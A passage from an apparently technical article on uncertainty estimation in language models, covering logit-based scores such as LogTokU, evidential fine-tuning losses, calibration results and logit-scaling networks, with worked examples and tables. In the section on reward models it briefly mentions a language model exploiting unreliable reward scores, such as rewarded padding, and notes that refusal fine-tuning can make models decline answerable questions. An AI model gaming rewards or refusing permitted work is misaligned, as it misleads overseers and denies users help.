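The gradient leads to the same conclusion. The derivative of L with respect to z_k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the y_k each sum to 1, so the derivatives sum to zero. For either pair they are −0.12 and 0.12, so a training step raises the first logit by as much as it lowers the second. If logits were free parameters, training would never change their average.

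Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that the sum of the top K logits grows during training, provided the correct token is among the K. For a learning rate η, their update rules give

change in the sum of the top K logits = η × (probability outside the top K)

The logits outside the top K fall by the same total, so the gap between the leading tokens and the rest of the vocabulary grows. The full set of probabilities reflects that gap.

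The logits of the top K tokens also grow more slowly as those tokens gain probability. When they hold 99% of it, a step adds only 0.01η to the sum of their logits. In Ma and colleagues' thought experiment, a true count would grow a thousandfold between 3 and 3,000 appearances. With free logits, once the wrong tokens have little probability left, the same increase in examples widens the gap between the right and wrong tokens' logits by only about ln 1,000, or 6.9. A logit is therefore closer to the logarithm of a count than to a count, which fits alpha_k = exp(z_k) better than alpha_k = z_k.

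The proof also doesn't cover text the model has not trained on. Unfamiliar questions can be detected from their logits only if those logits stay lower than the logits for familiar questions. But each training step changes weights that all inputs share, so it can raise the logits for unfamiliar questions too.

### A proof that cross-entropy leaves the strength open

Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, state the problem as a formal proposition: cross-entropy does not identify Dirichlet concentration, their term for total strength. They assume that the training data can be classified perfectly and that the model is flexible enough to produce any logits. They then compare two sets of logits for the same example, each controlled by a number t:

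- The correct class has a logit of 0 and every other class has −t.
- The correct class has a logit of t and every other class has 0.

Suppose all C classes start with equal logits. A model can then favor the correct class by lowering every other logit by t or by raising the correct logit by t. Every logit in the second case is t higher than in the first, so the loss is the same in both, ln(1 + (C − 1) exp(−t)), and approaches zero as t grows. The total strength approaches a fixed limit in the first case and grows without bound in the second.

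With four classes, the logit vectors (0, −t, −t, −t) and (t, 0, 0, 0) give the same softmax probabilities and therefore the same cross-entropy loss. At t = 20, that loss is about 0.000000006 if the first class is correct. With alpha_k = softplus(z_k) + 1, however, the total Dirichlet strengths are 4.7 and 26.1, which give vacuities (the Dirichlet's measure of missing evidence) of 0.85 and 0.15. At t = 100, the vacuities are 0.85 and 0.04. A model can therefore have near-zero training loss with either high or low vacuity.

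The assumptions let the loss reach zero, but they matter less than they seem to, because shift invariance allows many possible strengths at any value of the loss. The proposition covers only what the loss determines, and the training procedure can still settle a quantity in a regular way when the loss leaves it open. Chun and colleagues respond by training a small network to rescale the logits separately for each input.

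Ma and colleagues write that LogTokU cannot be used on distilled models, which learn to match a larger model's probabilities, because such models lose the strength of evidence. But matching a teacher's probabilities q_k gives the derivative p_k − q_k, which sums to zero, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. The same is true of ordinary training, so whatever preserves evidence in ordinary models must come from outside the loss.

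### What could still tie logits to familiarity

A typical model calculates the logit z_k as the dot product of a vector w_k, which belongs to token k, and a vector h, which summarises the text so far. Adding the same vector u to every w_k adds u·h to every logit. This leaves the probability of every text unchanged, but it can change EU greatly, by an amount that varies from input to input.

Weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every training step, favours whichever of these equivalent models has the smallest weights. In that model, the output vectors w_k average to zero, so the average logit is zero for every input. If weight decay had enough time to achieve this, a raw top logit would measure how far the top token's logit is above the vocabulary average. This is a sensible quantity and may well grow with familiarity, but it would contain nothing that softmax discards, because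 one could recover it from the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

In practice the average need not reach zero. The Adam optimiser rescales each weight's update separately, so the updates no longer cancel exactly. Many models also use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so the vectors are shaped by both uses. The overall level of the logits could then reflect familiarity, the topic or writing style, or nothing useful, and measurement is needed to find out which.

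Some developers fix the level deliberately. For its 2022 model PaLM, Google added a penalty of 0.0001 × (ln Z)² to the loss, where Z = Σ_j exp(z_j) is the softmax normaliser. The penalty pushes ln Z towards zero, and it breaks the shift invariance because it is 0.04 for (20, 18) but 0.09 for (30, 28). When ln Z is exactly zero, every logit equals its token's log-probability. Both pairs then become (−0.13, −2.13), and LogTokU's formula gives a meaningless EU of −7.9.

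A normaliser penalty therefore sets the logits to the same level for every input, which removes the differences that LogTokU needs. The penalty acts only on training text, so ln Z could still drift away from zero on unfamiliar text. That drift may provide a different signal, so ln Z is worth recording for a developer with such a model.

Google's Gemma 2 instead caps its final logits by replacing z with 30 × tanh(z / 30). The logit pairs (20, 18) and (30, 28) become (17.5, 16.1) and (22.8, 22.0), giving first-token probabilities of 0.80 and 0.71 respectively. The loss depends on the level of the logits before the cap, because the cap squeezes high logits together. No capped logit can exceed 30, so EU cannot fall below 1/31, or 0.032. A threshold chosen on an uncapped model, where logits can pass 40, would not transfer to a capped one.

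### What measurements show

The clearest support for LogTokU's interpretation of logits comes from an experiment in which Ma and colleagues used EU alone. Llama models labelled the emotions in tweets, where several labels can be right. The software added a second label only when EU was low, and a wrong second label reduced the score. EU beat the best alternative on all six models. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it scored 86.2%, compared with 74.9% for an entropy-based rule.

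The smallest lead, 1.6 percentage points, was on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which Meta trained partly on the output probabilities of larger models. This fits the concession about distillation, though it is only one model. The comparison also left out an obvious alternative, the probability of the second label, so it does not establish that the overall level of the logits helped.

Other results suggest the opposite. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) tests a score called Logit Magnitude, which sums the positive logits among the top K and treats a larger total as a sign of more uncertainty. On emrQA, a set of questions about medical records, the score reached an AUROC of 0.74 with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and 0.77 with a Qwen3.5 model of the same size. Treating larger totals as a sign of reliability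 would have given 0.26 and 0.23.

Zhu and colleagues also plotted the logits at each stage of the answer for the best and worst tenth of answers. For Gemma and Qwen, the worst answers had larger logits. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, the two curves almost coincided. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback had sharpened Llama's distributions until the logits saturated, but did not test this.

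They also compared LogTokU with self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from uniform. Self-certainty at a token equals ln Z minus the average logit minus the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so adding a constant to every logit does not change it. The table gives the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects more of the least certain ones. CoQA is a set of conversational questions about short passages.

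| Model | CoQA: LogTokU | CoQA: self-certainty | emrQA: LogTokU | emrQA: self-certainty | emrQA: Logit Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.671 | 0.714 | 0.722 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.704 | 0.627 | 0.514 | 0.705 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.652 | 0.544 | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.663 | 0.528 | 0.430 | 0.558 | 0.554 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.518 | 0.600 | 0.552 |
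| Llama 3 8B | 0.516 | 0.474 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.548 |

With every model, LogTokU wins on CoQA and loses on emrQA, so the subject matter evidently affects the result more than the model family does. The scores also combine tokens differently, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the logits' level.

On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, LogTokU and Logit Magnitude had AUROCs of 0.728 and 0.727 with the smaller Llama, although large logits have opposite meanings in the two scores. This is possible because LogTokU averages the least reliable tokens and divides by AU, so the two scores may depend on different parts of the answer. The result is still a good reason to check the sign of any such score on labelled examples before using it.

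All three datasets supply the passage that contains the answer. A model can fail on them by misreading the passage, even if its training data covered the subject well, so the datasets test only indirectly whether logits reflect training exposure.

The overall level of the logits has not proved necessary for detecting hallucinated tokens. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied answers from three Llama 2 models and one Mistral model, in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. They compared how well entropy, perplexity, token probability, the raw logit, and the mean and variance of all the logits identified hallucinated tokens. Entropy gave the clearest signal for the first token of a hallucination, with an AUROC close to 0.8. On later tokens, every signal was only slightly better than guessing. Snel and Oh reversed any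 signal whose average AUROC was below 0.5, so we cannot tell from their results whether hallucinated tokens had larger or smaller logits.

Scores that ignore the overall level of the logits can fail too. *UT-ACA* (2026) tested the gap between the top two logits and the standard deviation of the top ten on Llama 3.1 8B. Both detected uncertain tokens poorly, and the gap performed close to chance.

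### A test for your own model

A developer can find out whether the level helps by removing it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, subtract the average logit in their proofs for this reason, since softmax determines logits only up to a constant. The same subtraction works as an experiment:

1. Generate one answer to each of several hundred questions with known answers. At every token, save the top K logits and the average logit over the whole vocabulary.
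2. Calculate the LogTokU score from the raw logits.
3. Subtract each token's vocabulary average from its top K logits, then add one fixed constant, the same for all tokens and questions, to keep the values positive. The average of all the saved averages is a reasonable choice. Calculate the score again.
4. Use the saved vocabulary average as a score by itself.
5. Compare the AUROCs, resampling the questions to see how much the differences vary by chance.

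Suppose the vocabulary averages are 2 for (20, 18) and 12 for (30, 28). Subtracting the averages turns both pairs into (18, 16), and adding a constant of 7 turns both into (25, 23), with an EU of 0.04. The original pairs differed only because their vocabulary averages differed. If both averages are 2, the pairs become (25, 23) and (35, 33) and keep different EUs, because the second pair's logits are further above the average.

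The average subtracted from the logits must cover the whole vocabulary. EU depends only on the average of the top K logits, so subtracting that average would make EU identical at every token.

If the score works equally well after the subtraction, the useful information was in the differences between logits, and log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary would have been enough. If the score gets clearly worse, the level carries information in that model that LogTokU can use and no probability-based score can. If the score improves, the level was adding noise. The result applies only to the model and kind of question tested, and fine-tuning can change it.

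A second experiment draws a random constant for each answer and adds it to all of that answer's logits. The constants have a spread similar to that of the saved averages. Adding them doesn't change the model's probabilities, so entropy and average log-probability also stay the same. The fall in LogTokU's AUROC measures how strongly the score depends on the overall level of the logits. This experiment cannot show whether the original level was informative, because random constants would damage a good signal and may also disturb a useless one.

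Neither experiment directly tests the claim about training exposure. For a model with public training data, a developer can count how often each fact appears and check whether EU falls as the count rises among questions where the model's top probability is similar. If top probability isn't held similar, a correlation could arise just because models are more confident about common facts, which the probabilities already show.

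## Fine-tuning a model with an evidential loss

Ordinary training leaves the overall level of the logits undetermined, so a developer who can train the model may prefer a loss that depends on that level. Evidential fine-tuning replaces both the softmax function and the cross-entropy loss. Most published tests of evidential fine-tuning on large language models use questions with a short, fixed list of answers. On these questions, the method makes models much less overconfident, but the amount of evidence they output depends heavily on the details of the loss.

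### From answer letters to a Dirichlet

In Li and colleagues' set-up, the prompt contains a question and several options, usually labelled A to D, and the model has to answer with one letter. The method uses only the logits of those letters. It takes softplus(z_k) as the evidence for each letter, adds 1 to get alpha_k, and divides each alpha_k by the total strength (the sum of the alphas) to get a probability. With only four classes, moderate evidence is enough for a confident answer.

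Suppose the logits are 4, 0, −1 and −2.

| Letter | Logit | Softmax probability | Evidence | Alpha | Evidential probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.97 | 4.02 | 5.02 | 0.55 |
| B | 0 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.19 |
| C | −1 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.14 |
| D | −2 | <0.01 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.12 |

The total strength is 9.15, so the vacuity is 4 / 9.15 = 0.44. Both methods choose A, but its evidential probability is much lower than its softmax probability because softplus grows far more slowly than the exponential. The evidential results also depend on the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to all four leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers A's evidential probability to 0.33 and the vacuity to 0.09.

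Because every wrong letter keeps an alpha of at least 1, the top probability with this kind of output cannot exceed 1 − (K − 1) / alpha_0, as Wang (2026) proves in *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction*. With four letters, a probability of 0.97 therefore requires a total strength of at least 100 and a vacuity of at most 0.04. The model cannot report a confident answer based on little evidence, which is one of the cases the second number was meant to help identify. Wang avoids this restriction by having the network output the mean and the total strength separately.

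### The loss, term by term

Sensoy and colleagues start from the squared difference between the class probabilities and the label, and average it over the Dirichlet. If y_k is 1 for the correct letter and 0 for the others, and m_k = alpha_k / alpha_0, the result is

L = Σ_k (y_k − m_k)² + Σ_k m_k(1 − m_k) / (alpha_0 + 1)

The first sum is the error of the mean prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which shrinks as total strength grows. (Li and colleagues' paper prints alpha_k + 1 in the variance's denominator where alpha_0 + 1 is correct, so it is safer to copy the formula from Sensoy and colleagues.)

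A third term penalises evidence for wrong letters. It replaces the correct letter's alpha with 1, leaves the others alone, and measures how far the resulting Dirichlet is from the one with no evidence. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With a_k for the modified alphas and a_0 for their sum,

KL = ln Γ(a_0) − ln Γ(K) − Σ_k ln Γ(a_k) + Σ_k (a_k − 1) [ψ(a_k) − ψ(a_0)]

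where Γ is the gamma function. The full loss is L + λ KL. Sensoy and colleagues raise λ from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data. A full penalty from the start could push misclassified examples to zero evidence before the network had learned to classify them.

For the logits in the example, the terms are as follows.

| Term | If A is correct | If B is correct |
|---|---|---|
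| Error | 0.274 | 1.001 |
| Variance | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| KL penalty | 0.161 | 1.357 |
| Total with λ = 1 | 0.50 | 2.42 |

If B is correct, most of the loss comes from the KL penalty, because the model has about 4 units of evidence for a wrong letter. Sensoy and colleagues also considered two logarithmic losses, ln alpha_0 − ln alpha_y and ψ(alpha_0) − ψ(alpha_y), where y is the correct class. They chose squared error because the logarithmic losses produced excessively high belief masses and less stable training.

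### Why the evidence keeps growing

None of the three terms limits the evidence for the correct letter. The KL penalty leaves that letter out, and the other two terms fall as its evidence grows. The table shows this for four letters when the wrong ones have no evidence, which makes the KL penalty zero.

| Evidence for the correct letter | Its probability | Error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.786 | 0.061 | 0.024 |
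| 100 | 0.971 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.000012 | 0.000006 |

The loss reaches zero only at infinite evidence. The evidence grows more slowly as the loss shrinks, so its final amount depends on how long training lasts and on any other constraints on the network.

The KL penalty indirectly limits how much evidence the network produces. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* compares networks trained with and without the penalty on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the penalty, the average test image had 283 units of evidence for the correct class and 1.7 for the others combined, compared with 1,123 and 49 without it. These averages give nearly the same probability for the correct class, about 0.96 with the penalty and 0.95 without, but vacuity falls from 0.03 to 0.01 when the penalty is removed. The training images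 were the same, so the difference in vacuity came from the loss.

Wang found a larger difference in a small network that predicts the next of 54 possible characters. The network was trained with the digamma loss, ψ(alpha_0) − ψ(alpha_y). Wang proves that this loss always falls when total strength rises and the mean stays fixed. Without a KL penalty, the median total strength was 22,061. With one, it was 55, close to the 54 of a Dirichlet with no evidence for any character. These results make it hard to read evidence as a count of observations. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, likewise conclude that when evidential methods do well on practical tasks, they do so despite quantifying uncertainty poorly.

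A correct letter with a very negative logit gains evidence slowly during training, because the gradient reaching that logit is multiplied by the slope of softplus. The slope is 0.5 at a logit of 0 but only 0.007 at −5. Pandey and colleagues add a term that rewards evidence for the correct class, though they tested it on images and not on language models.

### Earlier ways of limiting evidence

Researchers working on image classifiers had already proposed several changes to the loss, and Li and colleagues tested three of them on language models.

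*Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces I-EDL, a method designed for ambiguous examples. A handwritten 4 that resembles a 9 still has the label 4, so the standard loss discourages any evidence for 9. I-EDL multiplies each class's squared error by ψ′(alpha_k), where ψ′ is the derivative of the digamma function. This weight falls from 1.64 for a class with no evidence to 0.10 for a class with 10 units, so the network can keep some evidence for a plausible alternative. Another term grows with the alphas and discourages excessive evidence.

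R-EDL replaces the 1 in alpha_k = e_k + 1 with an adjustable constant and drops the variance term. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* notes that subjective logic does not require the value 1. With four letters and a constant of 0.1, 10 units of evidence give a probability of 0.97. With a constant of 1, the same probability takes 100 units. Dropping the variance term does not stop the evidence from growing, however. For four letters and large amounts of evidence, that term makes up only a third of the loss, and the error term also reaches zero only at infinite evidence. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* also drops the KL penalty, because a badly written 3 should produce some evidence for 8.

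*A Variational Dirichlet Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2018) introduced VID, which treats the network's Dirichlet as an approximation to a Bayesian posterior, the belief that results from updating a prior after seeing the label. The loss is ψ(alpha_0) − ψ(alpha_y) plus the KL divergence from the network's Dirichlet to the prior. If the prior is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the first letter is correct, the loss is lowest at (2, 1, 1, 1), which is the belief after one observation. This limits the evidence, but the top probability at that minimum is only 0.4. The paper's best results used a prior that copies the network's own alpha for the correct class, which removes the limit.

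### Penalising large logits: IB-EDL

Li and colleagues' own method, IB-EDL, penalises large logits directly. It takes its name from the information bottleneck, a principle for training a network to keep the information in its input that predicts the label and discard the rest. If X is the question, Y the answer and Z an intermediate quantity, training should maximise

I(Z, Y) − β I(Z, X)

where I is mutual information and β sets how strongly to compress.

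IB-EDL uses the logits of the answer letters as Z and makes them random. For each training question:

1. The network outputs a mean μ_k and a spread σ_k for each letter's logit. The second output comes from an extra copy of the model's final layer.
2. The software draws 20 sets of logits from Gaussian distributions with these means and spreads.
3. It turns each set into alphas with softplus, calculates L for each, and averages the results.
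4. It adds β times the KL divergence between these Gaussians and a standard Gaussian, which has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. This penalty is Σ_k ½(μ_k² + σ_k² − 1 − 2 ln σ_k).
5. Training then updates the LoRA weights to lower the total.

The paper calls σ_k a variance, but its penalty formula is correct only if σ_k is a standard deviation. IB-EDL does not need the separate KL penalty on wrong-letter evidence.

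To answer a question, the software again draws 20 sets of logits, averages them, and calculates the alphas and the vacuity from the average. This average differs from the means μ_k only by sampling noise, so a developer who needs repeatable scores could use the means instead. All the sampling happens after the single pass through the network.

The penalty grows with the square of the mean logit, so it keeps the evidence finite. In the earlier example with A correct, suppose the other logits stay at 0, −1 and −2 and sampling noise is negligible. With β = 0.001, the total loss is lowest when A's logit is about 12, which gives A a probability of 0.76 and a vacuity of 0.23. With β = 0.000001, the minimum is at a logit of about 85, where the probability is 0.95 and the vacuity is 0.04.

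Li and colleagues used these two values of β for Llama 2, the larger on ARC-Challenge and the smaller on SciQ. Vacuities from models trained with different values of β are therefore not comparable, and a threshold chosen for one will not suit another. The paper recommends a larger β when ordinary fine-tuning gives low accuracy and high ECE, or when labels are noisy.

Placing the bottleneck at the logits ensures that training with a log-likelihood loss maximises a lower bound on I(Z, Y). If Z were an inner layer, the rest of the network would only approximate the true probability of the answer given Z. The error could have either sign, so training might no longer maximise a lower bound. After the logits there is nothing left to learn, because fixed formulas produce the alphas and the answer's probability is exactly alpha_y / alpha_0. Li and colleagues instead train with squared error because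 it is more stable in practice, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the method they tested.

They justify the standard Gaussian by noting that a language model's outputs typically lie between −2 and 2. With logits in that range, none of the four letters could have a probability above 0.48, which may explain why β has to be so small. Other models can produce next-token logits above 40, so their range is worth checking before training. The penalty also pulls logits towards 0, where softplus still gives each letter 0.69 units of evidence, so a question the model has learned nothing about would have a vacuity of about 0.59 instead of 1.

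The extra layer adds 1.95% to the parameters of Llama 2 7B and 1.98% to its computation, even when it covers the whole vocabulary. On one graphics processor, Llama 3 8B with IB-EDL answered 68 questions a second, compared with 70 for ordinary fine-tuning and 26 for an ensemble of three models.

### Calibration on six datasets

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA on six sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and SciQ are about science, CommonsenseQA is about everyday knowledge, and RACE tests reading comprehension. Each cell gives the ECE in percentage points for ordinary fine-tuning, plain EDL and IB-EDL, in that order.

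| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 30.1 / 14.3 / 6.4 | 19.7 / 6.5 / 2.8 | 19.4 / 6.2 / 3.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.7 / 8.9 / 2.6 | 7.2 / 5.9 / 2.7 | 7.6 / 6.3 / 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 17.8 / 9.1 / 5.8 | 10.5 / 8.3 / 2.3 | 11.3 / 6.2 / 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.1 / 9.7 / 4.9 | 17.3 / 7.4 / 4.3 | 15.7 / 7.7 / 6.0 |
| SciQ | 6.9 / 18.7 / 5.0 | 5.7 / 11.1 / 3.9 | 5.0 / 7.6 / 5.0 |
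| RACE | 9.6 / 7.5 / 4.0 | 8.0 / 6.5 / 4.5 | 8.4 / 7.8 / 3.6 |

IB-EDL's accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of ordinary fine-tuning throughout. The ordinarily fine-tuned models were severely overconfident on the hardest questions. Llama 2, for example, got 68% of ARC-Challenge right with an average confidence of about 98%. Its NLL was 2.98, worse than the 1.39 it would have scored by giving the four answer letters equal probability.

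Plain EDL raised the ECE on SciQ for all three models, at least partly because of underconfidence. Llama 2 with plain EDL was wrong on 9.9% of SciQ questions, so overconfidence could have added at most 9.9 points to its ECE, even if it had been certain of every answer. At least 8.8 of the 18.7 points therefore came from confidence that was too low. The evidential head needs a large total strength to express high confidence. With four answer letters, a probability of 0.93 requires a total strength of at least 43.

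The earlier remedies had mixed results. Compared with plain EDL, R-EDL lowered the ECE in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset and VID in 14, but I-EDL did so in only 5. IB-EDL had the lowest ECE of all the methods in 13 combinations, Laplace-LoRA in four, and R-EDL in one, Llama 3 on RACE. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian distribution around the weights found by ordinary LoRA training and uses it to estimate uncertainty. IB-EDL had a lower NLL than Laplace-LoRA in nine combinations and a higher one in eight, with one tie. However, Laplace-LoRA answered only 6 questions a second.

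The comparison somewhat favours IB-EDL. Li and colleagues searched for the best β for each model and dataset, but ran the competing methods with their published settings where available. They also left out temperature scaling, the common remedy for overconfidence that takes the least computation. It divides all the logits by one constant chosen on held-out questions. ARC-Challenge has about 1,100 training questions, so the model saw each one at least nine times on average during the 10,080 training steps. Stopping earlier might have reduced the overconfidence of ordinary fine-tuning too.

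ECE and NLL use only the mean of the Dirichlet, so these results do not test vacuity. The paper does not report how well vacuity separates right answers from wrong ones, but it does use vacuity to detect questions from other datasets, and IB-EDL did best in most of these tests.

### Training on wrong labels

Li and colleagues also randomly changed the answer labels of 30% of the training questions and tested the models on correctly labelled questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

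| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: IB-EDL | ECE: ordinary | ECE: EDL | ECE: IB-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 57.7% | 68.5% | 13.3 | 11.0 | 6.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.3% | 88.1% | 8.5 | 24.3 | 19.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.8% | 86.1% | 3.7 | 41.3 | 17.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.0% | 79.6% | 8.4 | 34.2 | 11.7 |
| SciQ | 92.6% | 93.5% | 16.3 | 48.4 | 25.0 |
| RACE | 86.9% | 87.0% | 19.6 | 34.9 | 23.4 |

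IB-EDL was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on all six datasets with each of the three models, and it was the most accurate method in 12 of the 18 cases. But its ECE was worse than ordinary fine-tuning's on five of the six datasets for each model. The paper bases its conclusion about calibration only on a comparison among evidential methods. *When to Say "I'm Not Sure"* (2025), from the researchers' institute, the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), describes the models trained on noisy labels as "stable and reliable", which fits their accuracy but not their ECE.

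The likely cause is again underconfidence. If about 70% of training labels are correct, a model that learns this rate accurately will give its answers a confidence of about 0.7. On SciQ, where Llama 3 with IB-EDL got 93.5% of questions right, that would produce an ECE of about 23, close to the 25.0 in the table. Ordinary fine-tuning was probably better calibrated because its overconfidence partly offset this underconfidence. A developer who suspects label noise should therefore recalibrate the model on a small set of carefully checked questions.

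Li and colleagues suggest an optional correction that replaces alpha_k with alpha_k − ζσ_k, using a positive ζ for overconfident models and a negative one for underconfident models. The correction can move the probabilities in the wrong direction. In the worked example, if every σ_k is 0.5 and ζ is 1, the vacuity rises from 0.44 to 0.56 as intended, but A's probability also rises, from 0.55 to 0.63, because subtracting the same amount from every alpha increases the largest one's share of the total. The correction can also make an alpha negative, so the code needs a lower limit on the corrected values.

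### Beyond answer letters

All these results are for multiple-choice questions, where the model chooses among a few letters. In free text, several tokens can be right, but the KL penalty would discourage evidence for "Abraham" wherever the training text said "Barack", even where both would be correct. Li and colleagues leave generation to future work, partly because researchers have not agreed on how to measure uncertainty in free text.

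Wang's experiments on next-character prediction suggest a deeper difficulty. If a context appears n times in the training data, its examples contribute n times their average loss, and multiplying a loss by n does not move its minimum. Contexts that appear 3 times and 3,000 times therefore have the same best output if they have the same mix of continuations. This is true of any loss that is computed separately for each example, including evidential losses. The count can still affect the trained model indirectly, for example because rare contexts receive fewer updates.

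To test this, Wang trained small networks on *Moby-Dick* and *Emma* and compared total strength with how often each eight-character context appeared, after adjusting for the model's confidence. With the standard evidential loss on *Moby-Dick*, the rank correlation was −0.006. Wang also trained networks with ordinary cross-entropy plus a term that pushes total strength towards the actual count:

(ln alpha_0 − ln(s + n))²

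where s is a small constant. The correlation was then 0.173 on contexts whose counts the added term had not used. Adding the term to an evidential loss instead gave only 0.051. With cross-entropy and the count term, total strength also detected contexts absent from the training text with an AUROC of 0.759, while entropy was no better than guessing, at 0.493.

The network had not learned individual counts, though. When Wang added eight more copies of some passages and updated the target counts, the logarithm of total strength should have risen by 0.82 for contexts that had originally appeared once, but it rose by only 0.016. The network had apparently learned what common strings look like. When contexts were 16 characters long, 97% of those in the test text had never appeared in training, and the correlation fell to 0.041. Prompts to a language model are much longer, so exact counts would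 be even less informative.

Total strength also predicted errors poorly. Wang ranked predictions from most to least certain and averaged the error rate as more of them were accepted. This average was 0.306 when ranking by entropy and 0.534 when ranking by total strength (lower is better). Total strength worked slightly better when it was trained on how well the prediction agreed with statistics of the training text, but combining this version with entropy improved on entropy alone by only 0.002.

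Distillation can also provide targets for total strength. Nemani and colleagues train a Dirichlet model to imitate a teacher that makes several predictions for each input, either by sampling its weights or by combining several models. The spread of those predictions contains information that a single label lacks. If the teacher's probabilities for a class average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the matching Dirichlet has a total strength of 23, but if the standard deviation is 0.2, the total strength is 5. On text classification, the student came close to its teachers in accuracy and uncertainty estimates with a single pass. However, it inherits any errors in the teacher's uncertainty estimates.

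Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, would be a natural use for an evidential loss. The language model can learn to exploit scores that are high but unreliable. Choosing the better of two answers is a two-class problem, which suits a Dirichlet distribution. A literature search in December 2026 found no reward model trained with an evidential loss, but it did find some that estimate uncertainty in other ways. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a model that outputs a mean and a spread for each reward, and subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from the reward.

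*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts several quantiles of the reward and uses held-out data to adjust the width of the resulting interval. The paper's example has four answers to a request for a brief tip. A padded answer gets a reward of 20 and a good short one gets 8. The usual standardisation within the group turns these rewards into +1.66 and −0.15, so training would reinforce padding. The paper's method gives less weight to rewards with wide intervals.

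The same search found no evidential method for training a model to refuse questions it cannot answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) surveys the existing methods. Some researchers test which questions a model gets wrong and fine-tune it to decline them, while others train it to prefer admitting uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. A third group adds a rejection token to the vocabulary and trains the model to shift probability to it when uncertain. The token's probability resembles vacuity because it and the probabilities of the ordinary tokens add up to 1, but it doesn't require a Dirichlet distribution. Fine-tuning for refusal can make a model decline questions it could have answered.

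## Adding evidence to a model that is already trained

Evidential fine-tuning changes the model's weights and tries to learn an amount of evidence from labels that don't include one. Two newer methods start from a model that already works. The Evidential Transformation Network (ETN) keeps the model's weights fixed and learns how much to scale its logits for each question. Evidential distillation trains a fast model to reproduce the spread of the many predictions a slow model makes for each input. Researchers have tested both methods on language models only with questions whose answers come from a short, fixed list.

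### Stretching the logits

ETN, which Chun and colleagues introduced, needs the logits of the answer letters and the last hidden state, the vector from which the model calculates those logits. For each question:

1. The model runs once and produces the logits z_k and the hidden state.
2. A small network turns the hidden state into the two parameters of a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers.
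3. The software draws 20 scaling factors from that distribution.
4. For each factor a, it sets alpha_k = softplus(a × z_k) + b, where b is one learned constant shared by all the letters.
5. It averages the means of the 20 Dirichlets to get the answer probabilities.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the small network has roughly 5 million weights. The draws take little time because they come after the single pass through the model. Results stopped improving after about 10 draws.

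The table applies three factors to the logits from the earlier fine-tuning example, 4, 0, −1 and −2, with b = 1.

| Scaling factor | Alphas | Probability of A | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.02, 1.69, 1.31, 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 41.0, 1.69, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 401, 1.69, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, and so do softplus and the shared constant. The top letter therefore stays on top in every draw, and accuracy cannot change. Using a separate factor for each letter could change the order. For instance, factors of 1 and 3 turn logits of 2 and 1 into 2 and 3. Chun and colleagues found that separate factors and full matrices often lowered accuracy, although separate factors gave the best uncertainty scores on RACE.

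The factor has to vary between questions because cross-entropy training does not determine total strength. With one factor for all questions, total strength would depend only on the raw logits, including their arbitrary overall level. A factor that depends on the hidden state can be smaller for the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

However, scaling the logits cannot undo a constant added to all of them. With logits of 20 and 18, softmax gives the first option a probability of 0.88, but no scaling factor raises its evidential probability above 0.53, because softplus is nearly linear for large positive numbers. A developer should therefore check whether the wrong letters usually have negative logits. If they don't, the developer can try subtracting the average letter logit before scaling.

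### What the scaling network learns

ETN still trains on labels. It turns each one into a target Dirichlet with an alpha of 10,000 for the correct letter and 1 for the others, and rewards the model's Dirichlet for being close to it. For each draw of the scaling factor, the loss is

L = −ln Γ(alpha_0) + Σ_k ln Γ(alpha_k) − Σ_k (alpha_k − 1) t_k

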